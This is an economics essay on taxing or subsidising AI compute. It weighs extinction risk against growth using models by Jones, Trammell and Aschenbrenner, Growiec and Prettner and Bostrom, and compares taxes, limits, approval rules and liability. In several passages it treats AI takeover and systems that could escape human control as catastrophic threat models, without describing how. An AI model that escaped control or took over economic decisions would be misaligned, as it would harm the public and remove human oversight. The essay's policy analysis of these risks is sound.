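Most of the benefit of compute is already reflected in its price. A drug company that rents a chip-hour for $2.35 expects to gain at least that much from it, and considers that gain when deciding how many hours to buy. That gain, like the dye works owner's earnings, doesn't affect the right tax.

If the drug company publishes its results and a rival uses them to find another drug, the rival's gain belongs in B. Part of the patients' gain belongs there too, because a company can seldom charge each patient as much as a new drug is worth to them. AI's total contribution to GDP is a poor measure of B because it also includes the much larger gains that somebody has paid for.

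### The case for a subsidy

Albrecht thinks the best tax on compute may be negative, meaning a subsidy. The argument rests partly on the standard advice against taxing intermediate goods, which businesses buy to make other things. Companies use compute for drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it would make these more expensive. Albrecht quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". This is a good argument against taxing compute to raise revenue, but it doesn't rule out a corrective tax, which charges producers for the harm they do to others. Charging steelworks for the damage their soot did to neighbours would have been justified even during the industrial revolution.

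The argument for a subsidy rests on two kinds of external benefit. One is learning by doing: chipmakers get better at making chips as they make more, so later buyers pay less. Albrecht gives no figure for this benefit, but it has an upper limit. Suppose the next four chips would cost $100, $90, $85 and $82 to make. If someone orders an extra chip now, the three after it cost $90, $85 and $82 instead of $100, $90 and $85. The total saving is $18, the difference between the first cost and the last. However many later chips there are, the total saving can't exceed the cost of one chip today.

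An H100 sells for about $25,000, which is more than it costs to make. Over five years of constant use, that price comes to 57 cents per chip-hour. Learning by doing could therefore reduce the illustrative rate from $2.81 to $2.24 at most, and only if all the savings went to outsiders. Albrecht concedes that almost all the learning may stay inside Nvidia, which would make this part of B close to zero.

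The other benefit has no such limit. Economists call steam, electricity and semiconductors general-purpose technologies because people use them across the economy, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions. A chipmaker can't charge for everything that inventors will do with its chips, and a customer who helps improve the technology doesn't collect the gains to later users. Albrecht is wary of this argument too, because people can claim external effects for anything they like. Albrecht also doubts that anyone knows how to design the subsidy. The conclusion is only that the case for a tax is not obvious.

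Albrecht doesn't account for catastrophic risk. At the illustrative rate, outsiders would have to gain $1.20 for every dollar the customer pays before a subsidy made sense. Some basic research may benefit outsiders that much, but the average chip-hour seems unlikely to. The same spillovers can also be dangerous, because cheaper chips and published methods help people who want to make weapons. The case for a subsidy is much stronger if the true harm is only a few cents per chip-hour.

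### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which came out in a journal in 2024, weighs extinction against economic growth. In the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

**g > δ × v**

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, dividing $250,000 for a year of life by $40,000 of yearly consumption. The right side is then 6 percent, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

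How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and v rises slowly. People should run the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, δ × v is 12 percent, and they shouldn't start, even with log utility.

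In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first adopt the AI. If they survive, growth is 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion, γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

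When γ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit, so even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger one. In the third column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones explains that this benefit is "in the same units" as the extinction risk, since both change people's chance of being alive.

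These limits on total risk don't determine the tax on one more unit of compute. With log utility, people in Jones's first model are right to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, whoever receives the gains from growth. But every year of AI use still imposes a risk that the users should pay for, worth 6 percent of consumption in the first year. If AI companies and their customers kept all the gains, B would be zero and the tax should equal the full 6 percent. If all the gains went to outsiders, B would be 10 percent, and the right policy would be a subsidy worth 4 percent of consumption.

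### Whether faster progress lowers the risk

The harm term could itself be negative, if more compute makes a catastrophe less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress may reduce the risk of catastrophe even when new technologies are dangerous. Suppose the hazard depends on which technologies exist, and the world must pass through a stage with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. If that takes 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the chance is 9.5 percent. If the world stayed at that stage forever, a catastrophe would be certain.

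Growth also makes people willing to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard as

**δ = k × A^α × x^β**

A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that people consume, and k, α and β are constants. The rest of potential consumption goes to safety, either as spending or as income people give up by banning risky products. Poor societies consume everything, so the hazard rises with technology. Richer societies get less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they cut x and the hazard falls. This is the "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the similar rise and fall that some economists expect in pollution.

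In their numerical example, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

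Long-run survival is possible in the model only if γ is above 1, and β is greater than α, so that a society that put all its new wealth into safety could reduce the hazard without becoming poorer. The full argument also requires that governments choose safety policies close to the best ones and that all technologies speed up together.

The last condition is the most doubtful for compute. More chips speed up AI directly, but they speed up vaccine or safety research only to the extent that people use AI for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. In Gan's model, which is closer to this example, safety researchers learn a certain amount each month, and extra capability research raises the risk.

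The result can also change if the danger comes from developing new technologies instead of from having them. Suppose the yearly hazard rises with the speed of progress to the power ζ. If the world moves twice as fast, it spends half as long at each stage, but the yearly hazard is 2^ζ times as high. With ζ at 1, the two effects cancel, as with the step hazard in Gan's model. With ζ at 2, total risk doubles. (Strictly, it is the sum of the yearly hazards that doubles, which is nearly the same thing when risks are small.)

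Faster progress is more likely to be safer under good policy, because people spend more on safety when the hazard is higher. In the model, once this spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which equals 5 in the numerical example. But this assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way, as testing wastewater for new diseases does. Some measures don't fit this assumption, such as protective equipment, which has to be bought again for each laboratory.

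A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that the argument for faster growth may fail if the danger ahead is very high, as it could be with advanced AI. A world that has to go through a period of very high danger is still better off getting through it quickly, but the objection succeeds if people can use the time beforehand to make that period less dangerous. The commenter adds that people can spend more on safety without slowing growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would agree, and they stress that their paper does not argue against regulating risky technologies.

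### Growth after an AI takeover

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches much more cautious conclusions. Growiec and Prettner assume that growth rises to 30 percent a year only if AI takes over the main economic and political decisions, and otherwise stays at 1.75 percent. With a discount rate of 3 percent and γ at 1.5, they find that people should accept the takeover only if its immediate extinction risk is below 0.28 percent. If AI is certain to cause extinction later, the takeover is worthwhile only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the takeover is never worthwhile.

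In that last case, the AI's goals are fixed before anyone notices the danger, so it spends nothing on safety as the economy grows. This removes the half of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that depends on richer societies choosing more safety. Growiec and Prettner expect the Kuznets curve to return if the AI can still correct its goals.

The 0.28 percent limit depends heavily on the assumed value of a year of life. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones values it at 6 years of consumption. With that value and the other settings unchanged, the limit would be about 16 percent.

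Their results for log utility also show why a limit on total risk differs from a price. People would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction for the faster growth if the alternative were no takeover. But they would also give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction from the same AI.

AI could prevent other catastrophes, which would add to B. Growiec and Prettner think this benefit is small compared with the danger from AI itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. If each American life is valued at $10 million, eliminating that risk would be worth at most $3.9 billion a year, or 1.5 cents per chip-hour on average. Preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics could be worth far more, but AI might make those more likely.

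### The cost of delay

A tax that slows AI also delays any medical advances it would bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this the centre of the argument in a working paper about people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would extend the average to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

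**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With constant death rates and a discount rate of 3 percent, that limit falls to about 44 percent.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer, given that about 170,000 people die every day. The best delay is usually less than ten years, though discounting lengthens it. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of safety progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. For many settings, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A constant tax on compute fits this plan badly because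 it also slows development.

Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic argues that the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance for policy. The reply is that concern for existing people is one part of a reasonable moral view and worth studying separately. That is fair, but someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a few years' delay would do them little harm.

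The right tax depends on how many deaths an extra chip-hour prevents, compared with how many it causes on average. In the illustrative calculation, ten times as much compute adds half a percentage point to the ten-year risk of extinction, or 0.05 points a year. Among 340 million Americans, that is 170,000 expected deaths a year. If the extra compute also cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.95 percent, it would prevent the same number, and the net rate would be zero. The value of a life cancels out, so people who disagree about it would still agree on whether to tax or subsidise.

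A 5 percent fall in deaths would be modest for a technology that might cure major diseases. But if patients and insurers paid for half the value of the treatments, only the other half would count in B, and deaths would have to fall by 10 percent. They would have to fall further if the government counted years of life instead of lives, because most people who die are old.

### Subtracting the benefit

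External benefits measured in money are easier to subtract, if someone can estimate them. The table uses several values of B, along with the $2.81 rate and the $8.90 mean from the earlier calculation with wide ranges for the risk and the elasticity. The last column is the chance, under those ranges, that a chip-hour's harm is smaller than its external benefit.

| External benefit per chip-hour | Share of the $2.35 rent | Net rate, starting from $2.81 | Net rate, starting from the $8.90 mean | Chance that a subsidy is right |
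|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 11% | $2.56 | $8.65 | 27% |
| $1 | 43% | $1.81 | $7.90 | 52% |
| $2.81 | 120% | $0 | $6.09 | 70% |
| $5 | 213% | −$2.19 | $3.90 | 79% |
| $10 | 426% | −$7.19 | −$1.10 | 87% |

If the external benefit is $1, compute should probably be subsidized, but a government that taxes expected harm should charge $7.90 because there is a small chance that the harm is very high. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, though a voter could reasonably find it odd to tax something heavily when it probably does more good than harm.

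When the harm is small, a smaller external benefit can make the net rate negative. With an elasticity of 0.01, the gross rate was 13 cents, and an external benefit of 6 cents per dollar of rent would reverse the sign. Counting every life in the world at the US value gave a gross rate of $94, which a $10 benefit would hardly change. But a government that counts foreign deaths should also count foreign benefits, so B would rise too.

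Even if the average net rate were zero, the government might still have good reason to act. Suppose every chip-hour brings $2.81 of external benefit, and a tenth of chip-hours do $28.10 of harm each while the rest do none. If all users respond equally to price, the best flat tax is zero. But the government should tax the harmful tenth at $25.29 per chip-hour and subsidize the rest at $2.81.

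## Choosing a rate when the damage cannot be measured

A legislature that wants to tax compute has to write a rate into the law, even if nobody can measure the damage from a chip-hour. It could use its best guess, or replace the guess with a limit, a test, a target, or a rule that companies pay for harm after it happens. Each of these still requires the government to have some information, but in some cases that information is easier to get than dP/dC.

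### Taxing the expected damage

Wide estimates of the harm do not justify a tax of zero, although people often argue that they do because nobody knows the right rate. Suppose a chip-hour has a 90 percent chance of doing no harm and a 10 percent chance of doing $28.10 of harm. The actual harm is then probably zero, but the expected harm is $2.81. Without a tax, a customer who values one more chip-hour at $1 above its price gains $1 by buying it and imposes an expected loss of $2.81 on everyone else. A tax of $2.81 prevents that purchase and allows any purchase the customer values at more than $2.81 above the price. Zero would be right only if the expected harm, after subtracting benefits to outsiders, were zero.

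To set this tax, the government needs only the mean of the possible damages. The trouble is that the mean may depend on cases about which it knows almost nothing. In the earlier calculation with wide ranges for risk and elasticity, the worst 1 percent of cases account for 42 percent of the $8.90 mean, and the worst 5 percent account for 69 percent. About 7 percent comes from cases where the chance of extinction within ten years is above 100 percent, which is impossible but which a lognormal distribution allows. If the government raised the top of its range for the elasticity from 1 to 2, the mean would almost double, to about $17. (With a fat enough tail, as in the dismal theorem, the mean could be infinite.)

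The median is steadier than the mean, but it doesn't reflect how severe the bad cases are. In the example with a 10 percent chance of harm, the median damage is zero, and it would still be zero if the possible harm were a million dollars per chip-hour. The honest course is to use the mean and publish the assumptions about extreme cases that produce it.

With a spread as wide as the one above, even a tax set at the correct mean would remove only about 1 percent of the expected loss from leaving compute untaxed. This estimate uses Knittel and Sandler's shortcut for damage that varies between users, which also works for damage that nobody knows, because in both cases one tax has to cover many possible values. The true share is somewhat higher, since the formula allows compute purchases to fall below zero in the worst cases. Still, better information about the damage would be worth far more than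 the best tax set without it.

### A tax or a limit

A government could instead limit how much compute companies use. Economists usually compare taxes with limits using a rule from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If the government knew everything, it could get the same result from either. The results differ when it misjudges how much companies value compute. Companies then use too much or too little under a tax, while a limit keeps the quantity fixed even if a different one would be better.

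Suppose the government expects the best level of use to be 200 billion chip-hours a year. At that level, the last chip-hour is worth $3 more than its price and does $3 of damage. Each extra billion chip-hours lowers the value of the last one by 2 cents. AI then turns out to be more useful than expected, which makes every chip-hour worth $2 more. With a $3 tax, companies buy another 100 billion chip-hours, until the value of the last one has fallen by $2. With a limit of 200 billion, their use doesn't change.

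If the damage is $3 per chip-hour at every level of use, the best level is now 300 billion, and the tax leads to that level. The limit rules out 100 billion chip-hours that would have been worth an average of $1 more than their price and damage, so it costs $100 billion. If instead the marginal damage rises by 6 cents with each extra billion chip-hours, the $2 gap between value and damage closes by 8 cents per billion, and the best level is only 225 billion. The limit is then 25 billion too low, and the tax leads to 75 billion too many chip-hours.

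| Rise in marginal damage per extra billion chip-hours | Loss with a tax | Loss with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 billion |
| 1 cent | $17 billion | $67 billion |
| 2 cents | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 6 cents | $225 billion | $25 billion |

The general rule is

**advantage of a tax = σ² × (v − m) / (2v²)**

Here v is how fast the value of a chip-hour falls as use grows, m is how fast the marginal damage rises, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about the value. The tax is better if v is larger than m, and the limit is better if m is larger. Weitzman's example of a large m is pollution in a river that is about to become unfit for swimming, where a little more does a lot of damage.

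Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula, because on average it makes the tax and the limit equally wrong. But this is true only if the damage is unrelated to the value of compute. Suppose more capable models make each chip-hour worth $2 more than expected and also make it do $2 more damage. The best level of use is still 200 billion chip-hours, so the limit is exactly right and the tax costs $100 billion, even if the damage per chip-hour doesn't rise with use. AI seems to fit this description, since companies will probably want the most compute when models can do the most good or harm, and this is perhaps the best argument for a limit.

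A dangerous threshold looks like another strong argument for a cap on compute. In the earlier S-shaped example, with a threshold at 100 billion chip-hours, the marginal damage at 50 billion is about $8.90 and rises by 45 cents for each extra billion. That is more than 20 times as fast as value falls in the example above, so a small error in setting a tax could let compute use pass the threshold.

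But a threshold justifies a limit only if tests or other evidence show roughly where it is. Suppose that crossing it adds 2 percentage points to the ten-year risk, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next four tenfold increases in compute. Each tenfold increase then adds half a percentage point to the expected risk. This is the logarithmic curve behind the $2.81 rate, on which marginal damage falls as compute grows, so a tax is better than a limit under the formula.

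Weitzman stresses that a government needs the same information to set the right limit as to set the right tax. To choose between a limit and a tax, it needs to know v, m and whether danger rises along with demand. It could also combine them, for instance by charging a moderate rate up to some level of compute and a much higher rate beyond it. Weitzman later found, in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), that when pollution crosses borders, each government should still choose by the original rule if the countries' uncertainties are independent. With AI, they probably would not be independent, because a breakthrough would raise demand for compute everywhere at once.

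### When developers and the government disagree

A developer may believe that its system is much safer than the government thinks. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study how corrective taxes work when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the government can't observe the developers' beliefs.

Suppose a system would earn $100 million, and society expects it to do $150 million of harm but the developer expects only $50 million of harm. A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs won't prevent the release, because the developer expects to pay only $50 million. The same tax would prevent it if the developer shared society's view. A tax of $150 million charged in advance would prevent the release however much harm the developer expected.

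The advance tax fails at an earlier stage, when the developer is deciding how to test the system. In the model, a developer can first release it to a limited number of users, learn something about the harm, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. The chance of learning anything from a test on n users is

**chance of an answer = (n/κ)^α**

where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is less than 1. A larger test is more informative but does more harm. An optimistic developer expects the results to be good and to lead to a profitable release, so it wants a larger test than society does.

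If α is 0.5, for example, the size of the test is proportional to the square of the expected later gain divided by the net cost per test user. Suppose the right number of test users is 1,000, and a developer who shares society's beliefs would choose that number under an advance tax equal to the expected harm. A developer who expects twice the later gain would test on 4,000. The government could bring the second developer down to 1,000 by raising the tax until the net cost per user doubled, but the first would then test on only 250. A cap of 1,000 with no tax would hold both to the right number, because both would otherwise run a larger test.

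The government can't solve this by asking developers what they believe and adjusting the tax. Optimists would owe more under the correct formula, so developers would all say they were worried. A tax could work if it confiscated the revenue of anyone who chose the wrong size of test, but it would then amount to a limit on test size, enforced by the tax office.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The government first decides whether a system is safe enough for general release or needs a limited test. After the test, it either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. They point out that Anthropic voluntarily took a similar approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos meant to reveal risks before wider deployment.

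In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Joshua Gans gets a better result from taxes. In his model, industries choose between two technologies, either of which might turn out to be harmful, and scientists choose which one to improve. He shows that, under a particular assumption about how research pays off, a tax equal to the expected harm and set before the second round of research leads to the best choices of both research and technology.

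The main difference is that everyone in Gans's model starts with the same estimate of the probability of harm and revises it in the same way, so the government and the company expect the same harm. The timing also differs. Gans's tax applies after a first period of use, and companies do not have to choose the size of a test, which they could get wrong. At the corresponding stage in the other model, a tax also leads to the right decision about release. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, and mostly about testing.

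The assumption of shared beliefs is hard to defend for AI, where well-known experts put the risk anywhere from effectively zero to 99 percent. Under the approval rule, the regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, but it still has to estimate society's expected harm and compare it with the benefit. That is easier than setting a rate, because a yes or no decision can be right even if the estimate of harm is wrong by a factor of ten.

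The test also has to be safe. In the model, harm is proportional to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. But a system that could escape human control might do as much harm with 1,000 users as with a million. Guerreiro and colleagues treat releases that can't be undone as a special case, in which the government runs no test and allows only systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. For catastrophic risk, most of the testing would therefore have to happen before anyone outside the laboratory used the system, and a government might have to approve large training runs as well as releases.

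Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a way to keep using a price when people disagree. Each company pays or receives an amount that depends on how far its activity is from the market average and on an outcome that everyone can observe later. If three companies use 10, 20 and 30 million chip-hours, and the year's outcome sets the price at $2 per chip-hour, the third pays $20 million and the first receives $20 million. Each company then acts on its own information about the outcome without having to disclose it. This could suit harms that show up every year, such as cybercrime, but not extinction, because the outcome would come too late for anyone to pay.

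### Starting high or starting low

A government may learn more about the danger while the tax is in force. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster, if some industries couldn't give it up afterwards. In their model, people learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster is a little evidence that none is coming.

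The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. In one numerical example, people initially believe there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. Adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the damage grows with its power.

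Companies would adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this is

**tax = μ × λ × η × (d − f) × Q / (ρ − g)**

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the disaster's yearly chance if one is coming, and η is the chance that an industry can't switch back. The damage to society is d and the part that falls on the company is f, both as multiples of the technology's quality, Q. The discount rate is ρ and the technology's growth rate is g. With the example's figures, a discount rate of 4 percent, and damage not borne by the company equal to an industry's output, the tax is 36 percent of output if g is 2.6 percent and 250 percent if g is 3.8 percent.

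While no disaster happens, the tax changes each year by about

**g − λ × (1 − μ)**

In the example with slower growth, the tax changes by 2.6 percent minus 4 percent a year, so it starts high and falls by 1.4 percent a year. If people initially believed there was a 50 percent chance of danger and g were 3.8 percent, the tax would rise for about 23 years before falling. If the disaster took 100 years to arrive on average, people would learn very little from a year without one, and the tax would keep rising until it happened.

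How the rate should change over time depends on whether people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows more powerful, which may be unlikely with AI. A year without serious harm from current models is weak evidence about next year's models, which may have abilities nobody has seen. Regulators could sensibly apply the high starting rate to each new generation of frontier models and lower it as that generation builds up a safety record. A single rate for all compute that started high in 2027 and fell on a fixed schedule would be falling just as new dangers arrived.

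The case for starting high also depends on learning about harms by waiting. In a separate paper on the speed of adoption, Gans (2024) considers what happens when people learn about harms by using AI. Faster adoption can then be better, as long as it can be reversed, because problems come to light sooner. Reversibility varies across the AI industry. Companies can switch off chips, and a higher tax per chip-hour would apply to chips they had already bought, so a low rate on ordinary use leaves room to correct a mistake. Nobody can recall published weights or an engineered pathogen. This favours a high initial rate for compute that creates new capabilities and a low one for running models with a good record.

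Another problem with a uniform tax, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, is that it delays adoption but can't change the order in which industries adopt. If the most dangerous industry bears little of the damage, it will adopt first at any tax rate. The government can do better by barring such industries from using the technology until it looks safer, and better still by combining that ban with a tax. To do this, it has to know which uses are the most dangerous, but it doesn't need an exact figure for each.

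*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a government that doesn't know what a developer might privately learn about a technology's harms and benefits. The policy with the best guaranteed result is no marginal tax on research up to a hard limit. The developer then responds as much as possible to what it learns. This policy is attractive when the right rate is unknown, because the rate is zero, but the government must then choose the limit with the same lack of knowledge. The policy also helps only if bad news about safety gives the developer some reason to stop.

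Whether the rate starts low or high, the government has to be able to change it. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while a minority in the Senate can block most regulation. Reconciliation would make it easier to raise a low rate after a warning, but also easier for the next Congress to abolish a high one.

### A price that meets a target

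Weitzman notes that, under the usual assumptions, every limit has a matching tax that leads to the same quantity. A government can therefore choose the limit first and then look for the tax that meets it. Britain took this approach in 2009, when it stopped basing its official carbon values on the damage emissions do and based them instead on the cost of cutting emissions enough to meet its targets. Officials used these values to judge policies rather than to tax emissions, but the same method can produce a tax.

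For compute, the calculation is

**tax = rent × ((use without the tax / target)^(1/E) − 1)**

Here E is the percentage fall in use for a one percent rise in price. Suppose the world uses 263 billion chip-hours a year at a rent of $2.35 each, and governments want to reduce that to 200 billion. The tax needed is $4.68 per chip-hour if E is 0.25, $1.71 if E is 0.5, and $0.74 if E is 1. Governments need to know how customers respond to price to set this tax, but they don't need V or dP/dC. They could learn that response within months by setting a tax and measuring how use changes. Or they could auction permits for 200 billion chip-hours and let the bidding set the price.

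The government would have to keep revising the tax because demand for compute grows so fast. If customers wanted 2.5 times as much compute at the same rent a year later, the tax needed to hold them to 200 billion chip-hours would rise from $1.71 to about $23. A fixed target for total compute soon becomes close to a ban on growth, so the target would have to rise on a schedule, which the government would have to defend.

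A government can't derive a compute target from a limit on catastrophic risk without knowing how compute affects risk, and trying to do so gives odd results. The table shows the tax that would cut the ten-year risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, assuming E is 0.5, next to the Pigouvian rate at today's level of compute.

| Risk added by ten times as much compute | Pigouvian rate | Tax that cuts the risk by 0.1 points |
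|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $5.62 | $1.37 |
| 0.5 points | $2.81 | $3.55 |
| 0.1 points | $0.56 | $233 |

When compute has little effect on risk, the Pigouvian rate is low, but the tax that meets the risk target is very high because it has to cut compute by 90 percent. A government with a risk target should look for other ways to meet it before relying on a compute tax.

A target for compute avoids this problem only because somebody has picked the number directly, and that choice still implies a view of the damage. A government that accepts a tax of $1.71 to hold use at 200 billion chip-hours is acting as if the last chip-hour did $1.71 of harm. If each American life is valued at $10 million, this implies that a million chip-hours raise the chance of extinction by one in two billion. Officials can at least ask whether they believe that estimate. A target has a better basis if it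 comes from something observable, such as how many large training runs independent testers can examine in a year.

### Liability and insurance

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, the government wouldn't need to set a rate. Each company would estimate the expected damage itself. If it bought insurance, the premium would be roughly that estimate plus the insurer's costs, which would reveal the price of the risk. The government would only need to determine, after harm occurred, who caused it and how large it was.

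Gans ranks liability above a tax if the government can tax only technologies it already knows to be harmful. A company that might be liable also considers unconfirmed dangers, while a tax limited to known dangers encourages a switch to something untested. In Gans's model, liability and the tax both do at least as well as a ban on using the harmful technology, but the model assumes moderate harm, less than twice the gain from one step of technical progress. Gans adds that a very large known harm strengthens the case for bans.

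Liability works much less well for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. If 340 million American lives are valued at $10 million each, extinction would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion in assets could pay less than one three-thousandth of that. If $2.81 per chip-hour is the right rate, the company's expected liability would be less than a tenth of a cent per chip-hour. After an extinction, no court would exist to collect the payment. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when a developer can't pay more than its revenue, liability leads it to release systems that are too dangerous, even if it agrees with society about the risk.

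In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, the law professor Gabriel Weil separates insurable risks, which ordinary damages can cover, from uninsurable ones, where the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for. Weil thinks courts could charge for uninsurable risks by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes two other parts of Weil's plan. Companies would be liable even if they hadn't been careless, and they would have to carry more insurance as their models gained dangerous capabilities.

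Suppose an AI system causes an accident costing $10 million, and one in a million accidents of that kind would have become a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The company should pay $10 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages, which is one millionth of the cost of the catastrophe. No company could pay $100 trillion after a catastrophe, so this method charges for the risk in smaller accidents that companies can pay for. The court would have to estimate the one-in-a-million probability, which is as hard as estimating dP/dC, but it would at least have the details of a real accident to work from.

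Weil's approach also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. Another article from LawAI concedes that the approach wouldn't work for risks that are unlikely to give any warning. It adds that courts couldn't reasonably hold one laboratory responsible for harm that occurred because its progress made rivals hurry. In the online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a supporter of punitive damages accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. The proposed remedy is higher damages for accidents whose causes are most closely tied to the larger danger.

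Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* analyses a similar idea for products such as self-driving cars. Chen and Hua find that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy, and can leave society better off even if it reduces research. A good liability rule can bring about the right research into AI's general risks. But when research is aimed at extreme risks, no liability rule gives the best result, because a company that pays for ordinary accidents gains from preventing them whether or not it also works on the extreme ones. Chen and Hua conclude that direct limits on extreme risks can do better.

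Liability also has side effects. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that relying on it alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse for frontier AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. A company that investigates a danger and records its findings may create evidence for a later lawsuit. Gans cites research showing that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if the cost of insurance against injury rises by more than the extra safety is worth to them.

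Compulsory insurance could still provide some of the missing information. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies, so a market might not form without a legal requirement. Suppose the law required a developer to insure against a single loss of $10 billion, and an insurer charged $50 million a year. The insurer, with its own money at stake, would be estimating the yearly chance of such a loss at no more than 0.5 percent.

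A regulator could try to extend that price to larger losses, but the premium fits more than one assumption about how the chance of a loss falls with its size. If the chance is inversely proportional to the size, the insurer's figure implies that the developer has a one in 68 million chance each year of causing a $3,400 trillion loss, and the expected harm is $50 million a year. If the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the size, it is one in 117,000 and the expected harm is $29 billion a year.
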